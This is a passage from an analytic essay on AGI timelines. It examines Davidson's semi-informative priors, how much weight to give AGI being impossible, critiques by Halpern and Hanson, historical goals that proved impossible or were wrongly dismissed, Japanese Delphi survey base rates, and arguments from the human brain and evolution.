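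Davidson did not take these results as evidence that AGI is impossible. He thought it implausible that the weight on impossibility would jump from 20% to 67%, which he took as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. Adding a slower forecast, as in the previous section, also avoids the jump. If the 80% on "possible" is split equally between first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the weight on impossibility rises to only 31% by 2020.

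For readers tempted to keep Laplace's original rule, Davidson gave an extreme example with 20% on impossibility and 80% on Laplace's rule. He reported that the weight on impossibility would rise to 92% by 2020 and that the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 1.6%. These figures are slightly off. Laplace's rule gives 64 straight failures a probability of 1/65, so the 80 percentage points on "possible" shrink to 1.23 while the 20 on "impossible" remain. The weight on impossibility is therefore 20/21.23, or 94%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 1.1%. A starting weight of 15% would produce the figures he gave. His point still holds, since a first-trial probability of 1/100, with the same 20% on impossibility, gives a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036, over five times the chance under Laplace's supposedly more optimistic rule.

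### When the failures count for more

The same test gives more varied results when trials depend on research or computation. In these cases Davidson assumed that by 2036 someone would spend $100 billion on computation for a single training run, in which an AI system learns from data.

| How trials are counted | AGI by 2036, no weight | AGI by 2036, 20% starting weight | Weight on impossibility in 2020 |
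|---|---|---|---|
| Research growing 11% a year, from 1956 | 7.9% | 5.7% | 28% |
| Research growing 21% a year, from 1956 | 11% | 7.3% | 33% |
| Research growing 21% a year, from 2000 | 16% | 12% | 25% |
| Computation, a doubling worth as much as a doubling of research, from 1956 | 22% | 11% | 50% |
| Computation, "lifetime" estimate, from 1956 | 16% | 11% | 38% |
| Computation, "evolution" estimate, very late start | 22% | 17% | 22% |

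Two of these rules give AGI a 22% chance of arriving by 2036 if it is certainly possible. Starting with a 20% weight on AGI being impossible lowers the first rule's estimate to 11%, but the second's only to 17%. The first rule counts failures from 1956, and computation grew so fast between then and 2020 that the rule gives AGI a good chance of having arrived already. Its absence is therefore substantial evidence that AGI is impossible. The second rule starts counting only when developers could afford about as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, roughly 10^21 operations. Under this rule, few serious attempts had taken place by 2020, so their failure is only weak evidence that AGI is impossible.

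The "lifetime" and "evolution" rules are based on guesses at how much computation AGI needs. Davidson used an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 in 30 years. The lifetime rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a single training run uses that much. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had already used about 3 × 10^23, so this rule also gave an early date for AGI. The evolution rule puts the 50% point at 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation performed by the nervous systems of our animal ancestors.

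Davidson says a 20% weight lowers the forecast by at most about five percentage points, which is true of the rules he favours. The falls from 22% to 11% and, in the previous table, from 18% to 5.9% are exceptions. In both cases the rule had assigned AGI a good chance of arriving before 2020. To use the record of failure against short timelines, a sceptic therefore has to argue that the early decades were real attempts, and that researchers in 1970 might have succeeded with the computers they had.

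### Very hard looks the same as impossible

A forecaster can give impossibility no weight and still think that AGI will probably never matter to anyone. Davidson checked how much probability his rules leave for AGI taking an extremely long time. For calendar-year trials with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived is still 3% after 10,000 years of effort and about 0.025% after 1.2 million. His table gives 0.002% for 1.2 million years, about a tenth of the correct figure. If the rule starts with half an imaginary success instead of one, the chance after 1.2 million years is 1.1%.

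When trials are based on research, the figure can be 41%. This assumes that the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. While the field is growing, each year adds a similar percentage to the total research done so far. After that, each year adds a smaller percentage than the last, and the time total research takes to double rises from 16 years to centuries, then millennia. The 1.2 million years therefore contain only about as many trials as the first 430 years would have if the field had kept growing.

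Suppose that after 2,500 years of effort someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be impossible or to follow this rule. Under the rule, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived is 54% after 2,500 years and 41% after 1.2 million years. More than a million further years of failure would therefore favour impossibility by a likelihood ratio of 54/41, or 1.3, and raise the weight on it from 50% to 57%. Nobody could tell the two hypotheses apart by waiting, so a forecaster has to look at other evidence, such as the theoretical arguments or how close AI systems have come.

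Davidson's 10% weight on "AGI is impossible" also covers the chance that AGI is possible but hopelessly hard. He considered a version of his model in which AGI needs so many independent breakthroughs that a century of work has almost no chance of producing them all. He thought it unreasonable to be confident of this but reasonable to give it some weight, and he did so by raising the weight on "AGI is impossible". His weight on strict impossibility alone must therefore be smaller than 10%.

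An earlier long-tailed forecast dates from 2013, when Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, proposed one for a related question. They tried to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much progress towards AGI was still needed, which they compared to an aeroplane starting to taxi towards the runway. They recommended a Pareto distribution, according to *New Paper*, MIRI's notice about their work. In its simplest form, the wait always has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted so far. After 64 years of failure there is a 50% chance of 64 more, and after 128 years a 50% chance of another 128.

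A Pareto distribution gives no probability to AGI never arriving, because the chance of success still approaches 100% over time, but under it continued failure does count as evidence that AGI is difficult. Fallenstein and Mennen noticed that the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply that the longer AGI took, the more confident a forecaster would become of success in the next year. After five centuries of failure, a forecaster using a normal distribution would expect AGI at any moment.

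Davidson's curves turn into Pareto distributions after enough failures. He objects to using a Pareto distribution from the start, because it would make someone who had tried to build AGI for one year as confident of succeeding in the next year as someone who had tried for 30 years would be of succeeding in the next 30. Ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly, and people already knew that when work on AGI began.

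### Can one number hold all this doubt?

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies reasoning under uncertainty, was one of four academics who reviewed Davidson's report. He called it the most serious attempt to estimate AGI's arrival that he had seen, though he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. His main objection was to combining several forecasts into a single probability. The 8% doesn't show how little confidence Davidson has in it, just as a probability of one half for heads doesn't show whether someone knows the coin is fair or has no idea how it is weighted.

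Halpern preferred to keep a set of probability models, each with its own weight, and to choose actions by a rule that accounts for their disagreement. The rule he favoured is to choose the action whose worst weighted regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between the result of an action and the best result available.

Davidson agreed that combining the models was a real decision, and that his rule for making choices, maximising average value, was only the default. In his reply, he gave an example where investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Five models have equal weight, and only one of them implies that AGI is near. On average, investing is worth 3/5 and not investing is worth 1, so the default rule favours not investing. But the regret from investing when AGI is far away is 1, while the regret from not investing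 when it is near is 2, so Halpern's rule favours investing.

If we add a sixth model, in which AGI is impossible, and give it the same weight as the others, the average value of investing falls further, to 1/2. The worst regret from investing is still 1, so the cautious rule leads to the same choice as before. A weight on impossibility lowers the average, but it hardly matters to someone who follows a rule like Halpern's unless it is so large that it leaves little weight on the models in which AGI is near.

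The two decision rules need different information, which a single probability doesn't provide. An 8% chance of AGI by 2036 could come from a 20% weight on impossibility and a 10% chance if AGI is possible, or from a 50% weight and a 16% chance. Two forecasters with those views would agree about 2036 but disagree about most other things, including how likely AGI is ever to arrive. Publishing the weight and the forecast given possibility separately, as Davidson's table of inputs allows, answers much of Halpern's objection without a new decision theory.

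Halpern also worried that the model omits some possibilities, such as a government turning against AI research, or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to a breakthrough, to stop it. These belong in the weight on "never", but Davidson's framework does not model them separately. Davidson accepted that it probably misses unknown considerations and said readers should treat it as one perspective among several.

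The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser criticised the precision of the result, which was 7.3% in the version they read. They wanted a wider range because the question was vague and the answer depended on many arbitrary choices. They also raised the more radical possibility that the evidence may not justify any exact probability. On that view, a rational person's belief about AGI by 2036 would itself be imprecise, which is different from saying that any exact number within some range would be acceptable.

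Their argument applies most strongly to the report's weight on impossibility. A first-trial probability can at least be compared with how long other technologies took, but Davidson had only intuition to choose between weights of 10% and 20%. His own test suggests that the near-term forecast can be fairly precise even if the weight is not. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, any starting weight from 0% to 20% gives a 3.2% to 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, but the chance that AGI ever arrives ranges from 77% to 100%.

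The economist Robin Hanson reviewed a draft of the report in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) and complained that a reader had to dig for its assumptions. He also doubted the shape of its probability curve. In Davidson's basic model, AGI is most likely to arrive in the first year of research, and the chance falls from then on. If the true distribution is a lump somewhere in the middle, the two curves will differ most in their early parts. Hanson would trust such a model more for the median date than for a low percentile, and the 8% by 2036 is a low percentile.

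Davidson tested a model that requires several independent achievements before AGI can arrive, which makes success in the first years very unlikely. He held the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, so the probability removed from the early years moved to later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100. Davidson didn't model the view that several of the achievements are still missing, because that depends on what AI systems can do. If three unrelated achievements remained after 64 years of trying, and each followed Laplace's generous rule, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%, even though AGI would still be certain to arrive eventually.

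### Forecasts that give no figure for "never"

A low probability of AGI by a given date is easily mistaken for a claim that AGI is impossible. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both say that AGI is possible and likely, and that they have staked their careers on AI.

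They list ten things that must all happen by 2043, and estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Five are technical:

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |

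Multiplying these gives 1.1%. The other five are disruptions the world has to avoid: regulation, a deliberate slowdown prompted by AI, war, pandemic and economic depression. The chance of avoiding all five is about 38%, which brings the total down to 0.4%.

A 10% weight on impossibility would reduce Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for 2043 from 0.4% to 0.36%, a negligible difference. They doubt only how soon AGI will arrive, and they expect much higher chances after 2043. Their definition is also stricter than Davidson's, because it covers nearly all valuable work and so requires robots. Leaving out the robot step alone would raise the estimate to 0.7%.

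Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, but argue that the steps are necessary and their estimates properly conditional. The steps would have to average about 80% for the total to reach 10%, and 90% for it to reach 35%. Their most pessimistic technical estimate, the 16% for running costs, depends heavily on how much computation the brain performs. They put this at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Davidson's figure. They allow for AGI needing far less computation than the brain, but a reader who prefers Davidson's figure will find cost much less of an obstacle.

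In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, drafted a full forecast based on computation. Her "biological anchors" draft estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when developers could afford it. A participant in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that her work gave a median of about 30 years and Davidson's a significantly later one. Davidson described her probabilities for the coming decades as slightly higher than his.

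Davidson built a simple model that leaves room for AGI never arriving. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10^21 operations and evolution's 10^41, or 4% for each, and reserves 20% for the case that AGI needs more than evolution used. After adjusting for the range that developers had already covered by 2020, the model gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 29% if it costs $100 billion. The reserved 20% works much like a weight on impossibility, because people may never be able to afford more than 10^41 operations. When Davidson also gave impossibility a 20% weight, the higher estimate fell to 22%. The two reserves may overlap, in which case using both would count the same doubt twice.

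In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky started from Davidson's figures of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, to be revised in light of evidence about AI itself. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder that published Davidson's report, concluded that forecasts of AI arriving this century need strong but not overwhelming evidence. His own estimates for the same years were more than 10%, about 50% and about two thirds, for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Davidson's figures explicitly included a 10% chance of impossibility, but Karnofsky didn't say how his remaining third divides between late arrival, impossibility and a world that never builds such AI.

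The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They leave out bans and lost interest, so any probability they don't assign to AGI's arrival must come from slow progress or impossibility, but the published figures don't separate the two. A reader who wants to include a chance that AGI is impossible has to choose that chance and multiply the published figures by one minus it.

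## How often ambitious technical goals prove impossible

Davidson chose his starting weight of 10% on impossibility by intuition. A forecaster might find a firmer basis in a group of similar cases, called a reference class, by counting how many past goals that resembled AGI proved unreachable. But AGI belongs to many reference classes. It is the aim of a serious scientific field, a hard problem in computer science, a way of automating work and a very old dream, and these classes have very different records of success.

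### Davidson's reference classes

Davidson considered four reference classes, but he used them to choose the first-trial probability, not the weight on impossibility. The table applies his rule to convert each first-trial probability into a chance of success within a century.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Success within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build and experts think feasible | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 25% to 67% |
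| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 50% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 44% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 37% |

The conjectures have the best data, although Davidson thinks they are the least informative about AGI. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia to estimate that half remain open after 117 years, so each has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any year. But disproving a conjecture also settles it, so the equivalent for AGI would be that someone either builds it or shows that nobody can.

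Davidson relies most on the class of ambitious and feasible technologies. In *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, he lists achievements from several sciences. Physicists hadn't discovered the electron in 1895, but by 1970 they had a theory of every fundamental force except gravity. They went from not knowing about the strong nuclear force to having the atom bomb in 15 years. Steam engines took 148 years to go from their first commercial use to supplying 80% of American power. The achievements took 78 years on average, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

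Davidson points out that everything on the list succeeded. Ideally he would have gathered success rates for ambitious fields, but he didn't, and he accepts that AGI, seen from 1956, might have had more in common with the failures he left out. He argues against correcting too heavily for this because researchers would probably have abandoned a hopeless goal early and most experts think AGI is feasible. He then divides the first-trial probability by three, from 1/100 to 1/300.

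The list is also weak because many of its endpoints were chosen in hindsight. Nobody in 1712 was trying to make steam provide 80% of American power, so the 148 years don't measure how long it took to reach a goal.

Dividing by three also treats the missing failures as slow successes. Suppose instead that two ambitious goals never succeed for every one that does. The chance of success in the first year is still 1/300, a third of 1/100, but later forecasts differ. In Davidson's version, AGI arrives eventually, and its chance of arriving by 2036, as estimated from 2020, is 4.2%. In the other version, the probability that AGI never arrives starts at 67% and reaches 77% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 2.1%. Choosing between the two versions requires knowing how many goals failed and why.

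### Goals that proved impossible

Greek geometers wanted to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. People were still trying in 1775, when the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining solutions to this problem, solutions to the related problems of doubling a cube and trisecting an angle, and designs for perpetual motion machines. All four goals are impossible, but the academicians could not yet prove this for the three geometrical ones.

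In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that a straightedge and compass can't double the cube or trisect every angle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. A straightedge and compass can only produce lengths that are solutions of such equations, so they can't square the circle. This impossibility applies only to those tools. Greek geometers had already squared the circle with special curves, such as the spiral of Archimedes.

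Failure played a larger part in the case of perpetual motion. Hermann von Helmholtz, who gave the conservation of energy its general form in 1847, started from the assumption that nobody can get work out of nothing indefinitely. In an 1854 lecture he described how earlier failures had led people to ask instead what must be true of nature if such machines are impossible. Centuries of failure therefore helped to suggest the law. Physicists came to trust it because it also made correct predictions about heat, electricity and chemistry, which James Joule and others could measure.

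The cases closest to AGI come from twentieth-century mathematics. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement in a basic system of logic is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. They first had to define exactly what a "procedure" was, because proving that something doesn't exist requires saying what would count as an example.

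Hilbert had set a similar goal in 1900, in the tenth of his list of problems. He asked mathematicians to find a process for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such process exists. That took 70 years, as long as AI research has now lasted, though most of the serious work came in the last two decades or so of that period, and the goal was a method rather than a machine. Still, a leading expert had assumed the goal could be reached, and able people kept working on it. Davidson uses these two signs to separate feasible goals from hopeless ones.

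In each of these cases, a theorem or a physical law showed that the goal was impossible. Long failure had made people suspect this and helped them decide where to look for a proof, but failure alone couldn't prove it, because many goals that people did reach had equally discouraging records until shortly before they succeeded.

### Goals that experts wrongly dismissed

Lord Kelvin wrote in December 1896 that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any form of flight except ballooning. In 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry one person would require some new metal or new force, because a machine's weight grows with the cube of its length but its wing area only with the square. On 22 October 1903 he suggested in the *Independent*, a New York magazine, that flight might belong to the problems "with which man can never cope". The Wright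 brothers flew eight weeks later. Newcomb's scaling law is correct, but larger machines can also fly faster, and lift grows with the square of the speed.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He was thinking of firing particles at nuclei, which uses far more energy than it releases because nearly all the particles miss. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each transformed nucleus would release neutrons that transform others. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found a suitable reaction in uranium in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

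Other dismissals also failed because they ruled out only one method. In 1920 the *New York Times* mocked the idea of rockets in space because they would have nothing to push against, but a rocket pushes against its own exhaust. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), a survey of experts for the American research organisation RAND, recorded a minority view that doctors might never correct hereditary defects because they would have to treat an embryo they couldn't reach. In 2023 British regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits blood-forming cells taken from patients, including adults.

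Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that a proof of impossibility has to cover every design, including those nobody has thought of yet, so showing that one design is unworkable is not enough. They add that optimists make the opposite mistake when they fail to imagine all the ways a project can stall.

The alchemists' goal of making gold is hard to classify as a success or a failure. Three physicists at Harvard made radioactive gold in 1941 by bombarding mercury with neutrons. Someone counting failures could record the goal as impossible with a furnace, achieved in a laboratory, or not yet achieved at a cost below the market price. Gordon and Helmer's science panel expected commercial production to become possible too. Its median forecast was that manufacturers would be making many elements commercially from subatomic particles by 2100.

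### Goals that experts wrote down in advance

Famous cases are a bad sample because people remember them for how they ended. Kelvin's error appears in collections of foolish predictions, while hardly anyone quotes the French academicians, who were right. A fairer count would start from a list of goals written before anyone knew the results.

In Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, experts' answers of "never" were a poor guide to what is physically possible. The study asked 82 respondents on six panels when various developments would happen. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. The median date for controlled fusion power was 1986, but no commercial power station runs on it yet. The median answer for a military force on the Moon was "never". Such a force is physically possible, but three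 years later governments signed a treaty banning military bases there. Control of gravity, which may well be physically impossible, got a median date of 2063, with about a quarter of the panel answering "never". Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the panel hadn't rejected it outright, and Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own review, counts it among the forecasts that clearly missed.

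The largest record comes from Japan, where the government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971 on which technologies to expect over the next 30 years. In 2009, panels of experts checked the 4,320 goals from the first five surveys. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% had come true at least in part. The older surveys had a larger share of goals that had come true in full, but the share that had not come true at all was no smaller. Yokoo concluded that the goals that had not come true were either out of reach for decades or no longer worth pursuing.

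That stable 30% includes goals that were possible but failed for other reasons, so it can't be read as the share of impossible goals, even though it resembles the flat end of the survival curves doctors use to estimate how many patients are cured. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure, but rival technologies had overtaken about 30% of the failed goals from the 1987 and 1992 surveys. Cost stopped deep-sea mining, public opposition held up the disposal of nuclear waste, and few people wanted newspapers delivered by satellite broadcast.

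The 70% is also generous. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), from a Japanese research institute, reports that about 20 years after each survey, only 10% to 28% of goals had been fully achieved and 16% to 36% had not been achieved at all. The rest were "partly" achieved, which could mean little progress. For example, by the end of 2009 the panels had already rated AI that mimics the brain's thought processes as partly achieved.

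The expected dates for some goals kept moving back, though no one had shown that the goals were impossible. In 1977 the experts expected that a way to stop cancer from spreading would exist by 1993. Each later survey moved the date back, and in the ninth, finished in 2010, they expected general clinical use by 2032. The experts were sometimes too pessimistic as well. In a survey completed just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, they forecast the cloning of livestock from body cells for 2015.

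### A base rate that depends on the sample

| Where the cases come from | Cases | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's list of successes | 11 | None |
| Famous wrong dismissals: flight, nuclear energy, spaceflight | 3 | None |
| Famous impossibilities: three Greek constructions, perpetual motion, Hilbert's two procedures | 6 | All |
| "Crazy-hard ancient ambitions" suggested by Davidson's reviewers, such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon | 6 | 5 |
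| Goals in the Japanese surveys of 1971 to 1992 | 4,320 | About 30% by 2009 |

In the first three rows, the way the cases were chosen determines the result. The ancient ambitions are a little better, but six examples chosen for being extravagant can't support an estimate. Nobody seems to have collected a large set of experts' "impossible" verdicts as they were made and then checked how many held up. The closest is a small study of mental health care, reviewed in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not, and 30 years later 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct.

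Only the Japanese surveys have a large sample of goals chosen before the results were known, so a base rate has to start there. Yokoo gives 13 examples of important goals that experts had expected to be met by 2009 but that weren't, and attributes seven of the failures to technical difficulty alone. Engineers have since achieved at least two of those seven, a storage device that writes more than a gigabyte a second and long-distance coherent optical communication. The remaining five include an HIV vaccine and the industrial use of room-temperature superconductors. If five in 13 were typical of all the failures, about 12% of the original goals would still be blocked by technical difficulty, and some of those will presumably be met eventually. Thirteen examples picked as illustrations are weak evidence, and the true share could easily be half or double that.

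AGI is much more ambitious than the typical goal in these surveys, such as a faster storage device, which is a reason to give impossibility more weight. But AGI is also an information technology, and goals in that field have been met unusually often, which is a reason to give impossibility less weight. Yokoo found a high rate of full success in information technology and low rates in energy and transport. Kott and Perconti report that forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% correct in computing and communications and less than about 50% correct in every other field.

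A forecaster who started in 1956 with a 12% probability that AGI is impossible, and used Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, would as of 2020 give AGI a 3.6% chance of arriving by 2036 and an 86% chance of ever arriving. Starting at 30% instead lowers these chances to 2.8% and 66%.

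## The human brain as evidence that AGI is possible

Researchers trying to make a room-temperature superconductor have no working example to study, but AI researchers have billions. Between them, human brains perform every task that AGI would have to perform. The simplest argument that AGI is possible starts from this fact:

1. Human brains are physical systems.
2. Human brains produce general intelligence.
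3. So physical systems can produce general intelligence.

Few scientists would dispute either premise, and the conclusion refutes the claim that the laws of nature forbid general intelligence. The brain also shows that general intelligence can use very little energy. It runs on 20 watts, which would cost 0.3 cents an hour at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Davidson's definition of AGI asks for more than a physical system. It asks for computer programs that cost no more than a human, which requires three further claims:

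4. A digital computer can reproduce whatever lets the brain perform cognitive tasks.
5. People can find a program that does this.
6. They can run it for no more than a human would cost.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain to birds, bats and insects, which showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. But birds did not refute Simon Newcomb's argument against aeroplanes, which was about machines much heavier than any bird. A natural example proves only that something is possible at that size and in those materials, so a sceptic can accept that brains think and still doubt that computers can.

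### From a physical system to a computer

The claim that a computer can do what a brain does usually rests on a conjecture, the physical Church–Turing thesis. The original Church–Turing thesis, from 1936, is that a simple abstract computer can work out anything a person could by following fixed rules with unlimited paper and time. The physical version is much stronger, because it holds that a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. If that is true and the brain is physical, then some program behaves just as a brain does.

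In a 1985 paper, the physicist David Deutsch restated the thesis as a physical principle that a single universal machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. An ordinary digital computer can't do this for classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and the computer can only approximate them. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that it was compatible with the principle.

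Given unlimited time and memory, an ordinary computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, but it can be much slower. To keep track of 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, an ordinary computer may need to store 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the brain relied on quantum effects at this scale, a program that simulates it on an ordinary computer would still exist, but nobody could run it.

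Mathematicians can't prove the physical thesis, because it is a claim about which laws nature obeys. The evidence for it is that physicists have never found a process that a computer couldn't reproduce in principle. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a counterexample on paper in 1981, a wave that starts with values a program can compute and develops values that no program can. But their wave needs infinitely fine detail, which matter made of atoms doesn't have. The physicist Roger Penrose suspects that a real counterexample lies in undiscovered physics, and that the brain uses it.

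To think as people do, a program would only have to simulate the brain to within the brain's own noise. The same neuron responds differently to the same stimulus from one moment to the next, yet people can still think. A sceptic who denies that any program could simulate the brain this closely has to claim that human thought depends on a process that computers can't even approximate, and nobody has found such a process in the brain.

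### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that AI of at least human level will arrive, probably within centuries. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts follow laws, and that people will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. Such an emulation would be AI, so he concluded that AI will arrive "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. A forecaster would count these defeaters towards the chance that AI never arrives, but not towards the chance that it is impossible.

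Chalmers counts a machine as AI if it is as intelligent as an average human. An emulation of one average person would fall well short of Davidson's definition, but a few thousand emulated specialists working together might meet it.

Several philosophers and scientists have denied that computers can match the brain. J. R. Lucas and Penrose argue from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human minds can do things no program can. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought doesn't consist of following rules. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to run on an ordinary computer. If the brain uses an exotic quantum process, engineers could build a machine that uses it too.

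This reply rescues Chalmers's conclusion but not AGI in Davidson's sense, because the exotic machine might not be running a computer program.

John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Davidson's definition also avoids it, because it only requires the machine to do the tasks.

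A sceptic could also claim that the mind has a non-physical part that affects what people do. Chalmers has some sympathy with the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but sees little evidence that it influences behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled, though, and a forecaster who agrees should assign a small probability to such an influence.

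The premise that people will be able to emulate the brain is the hardest to support. Chalmers relies partly on the claim that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, two critics of AI, deny that anyone could write down the necessary mathematics for a system as complex as the brain. Even if they are wrong, a simulation that works in principle may need more computation than people will ever have. A human brain contains about 10^26 atoms, so nobody will emulate one atom by atom, and emulation is practical only if most of the atomic detail doesn't matter.

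### Was evolution lucky?

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without planning or foresight, so engineers, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster. If this argument works, it supports the claim that people can find the right program, because a blind search has already found one way to produce general intelligence.

But evolution may have produced human intelligence by an extraordinary fluke. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares the possibility that human-level intelligence eventually evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Either way, anyone who asks how hard it is for such intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. The fact that humans evolved therefore seems to be no evidence about how hard it is.

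Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about how to reason with it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a numbered room, and you find that yours is one of the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Other philosophers add the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that many people exist. Before you see your room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in the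 first ten rooms then cancels that factor of 100, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. If easy evolution and a fluke seemed equally likely at first, the assumption makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely, because it would produce that many times more observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh such a ratio, which is a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many people like us should be certain that we live in one.

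A forecaster who uses only the self-sampling assumption needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. Shulman and Bostrom find some in animals outside our own line of descent, because observers could exist without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and so did crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours more recently. Evolution apparently doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal. It may still have needed such luck to produce nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or to get from clever animals to humans.

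The timing of evolution is another clue to how improbable intelligence was. Robin Hanson compared evolution to someone who has an hour to open several locks by trial and error, some of which would take 10 or 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails, but in the rare successes, each hard lock takes about the same time, however hard it is, and about that much time is left at the end. Life on Earth began about 4 billion years ago, and the planet has about a billion habitable years left, so evolution probably needed only a few very improbable steps. Hanson calculated that if there were seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. His model also makes it very unlikely that more than one such step happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

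Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it. The effect doesn't weaken the argument from emulation, because the brain exists and scientists can take it apart, however unlikely it was to evolve. Even if the brain evolved by a fluke, which would make AGI hard to find by blind search, the brain would be no harder to copy.

### How much computation the brain and evolution used

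The cost of AGI depends partly on how much computation it takes to match a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it. One is to count the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each receives a signal every one to ten seconds on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second.

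Carlsmith also used physics to estimate an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to match it, then 7 × 10^21 operations a second must be enough. Carlsmith found this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

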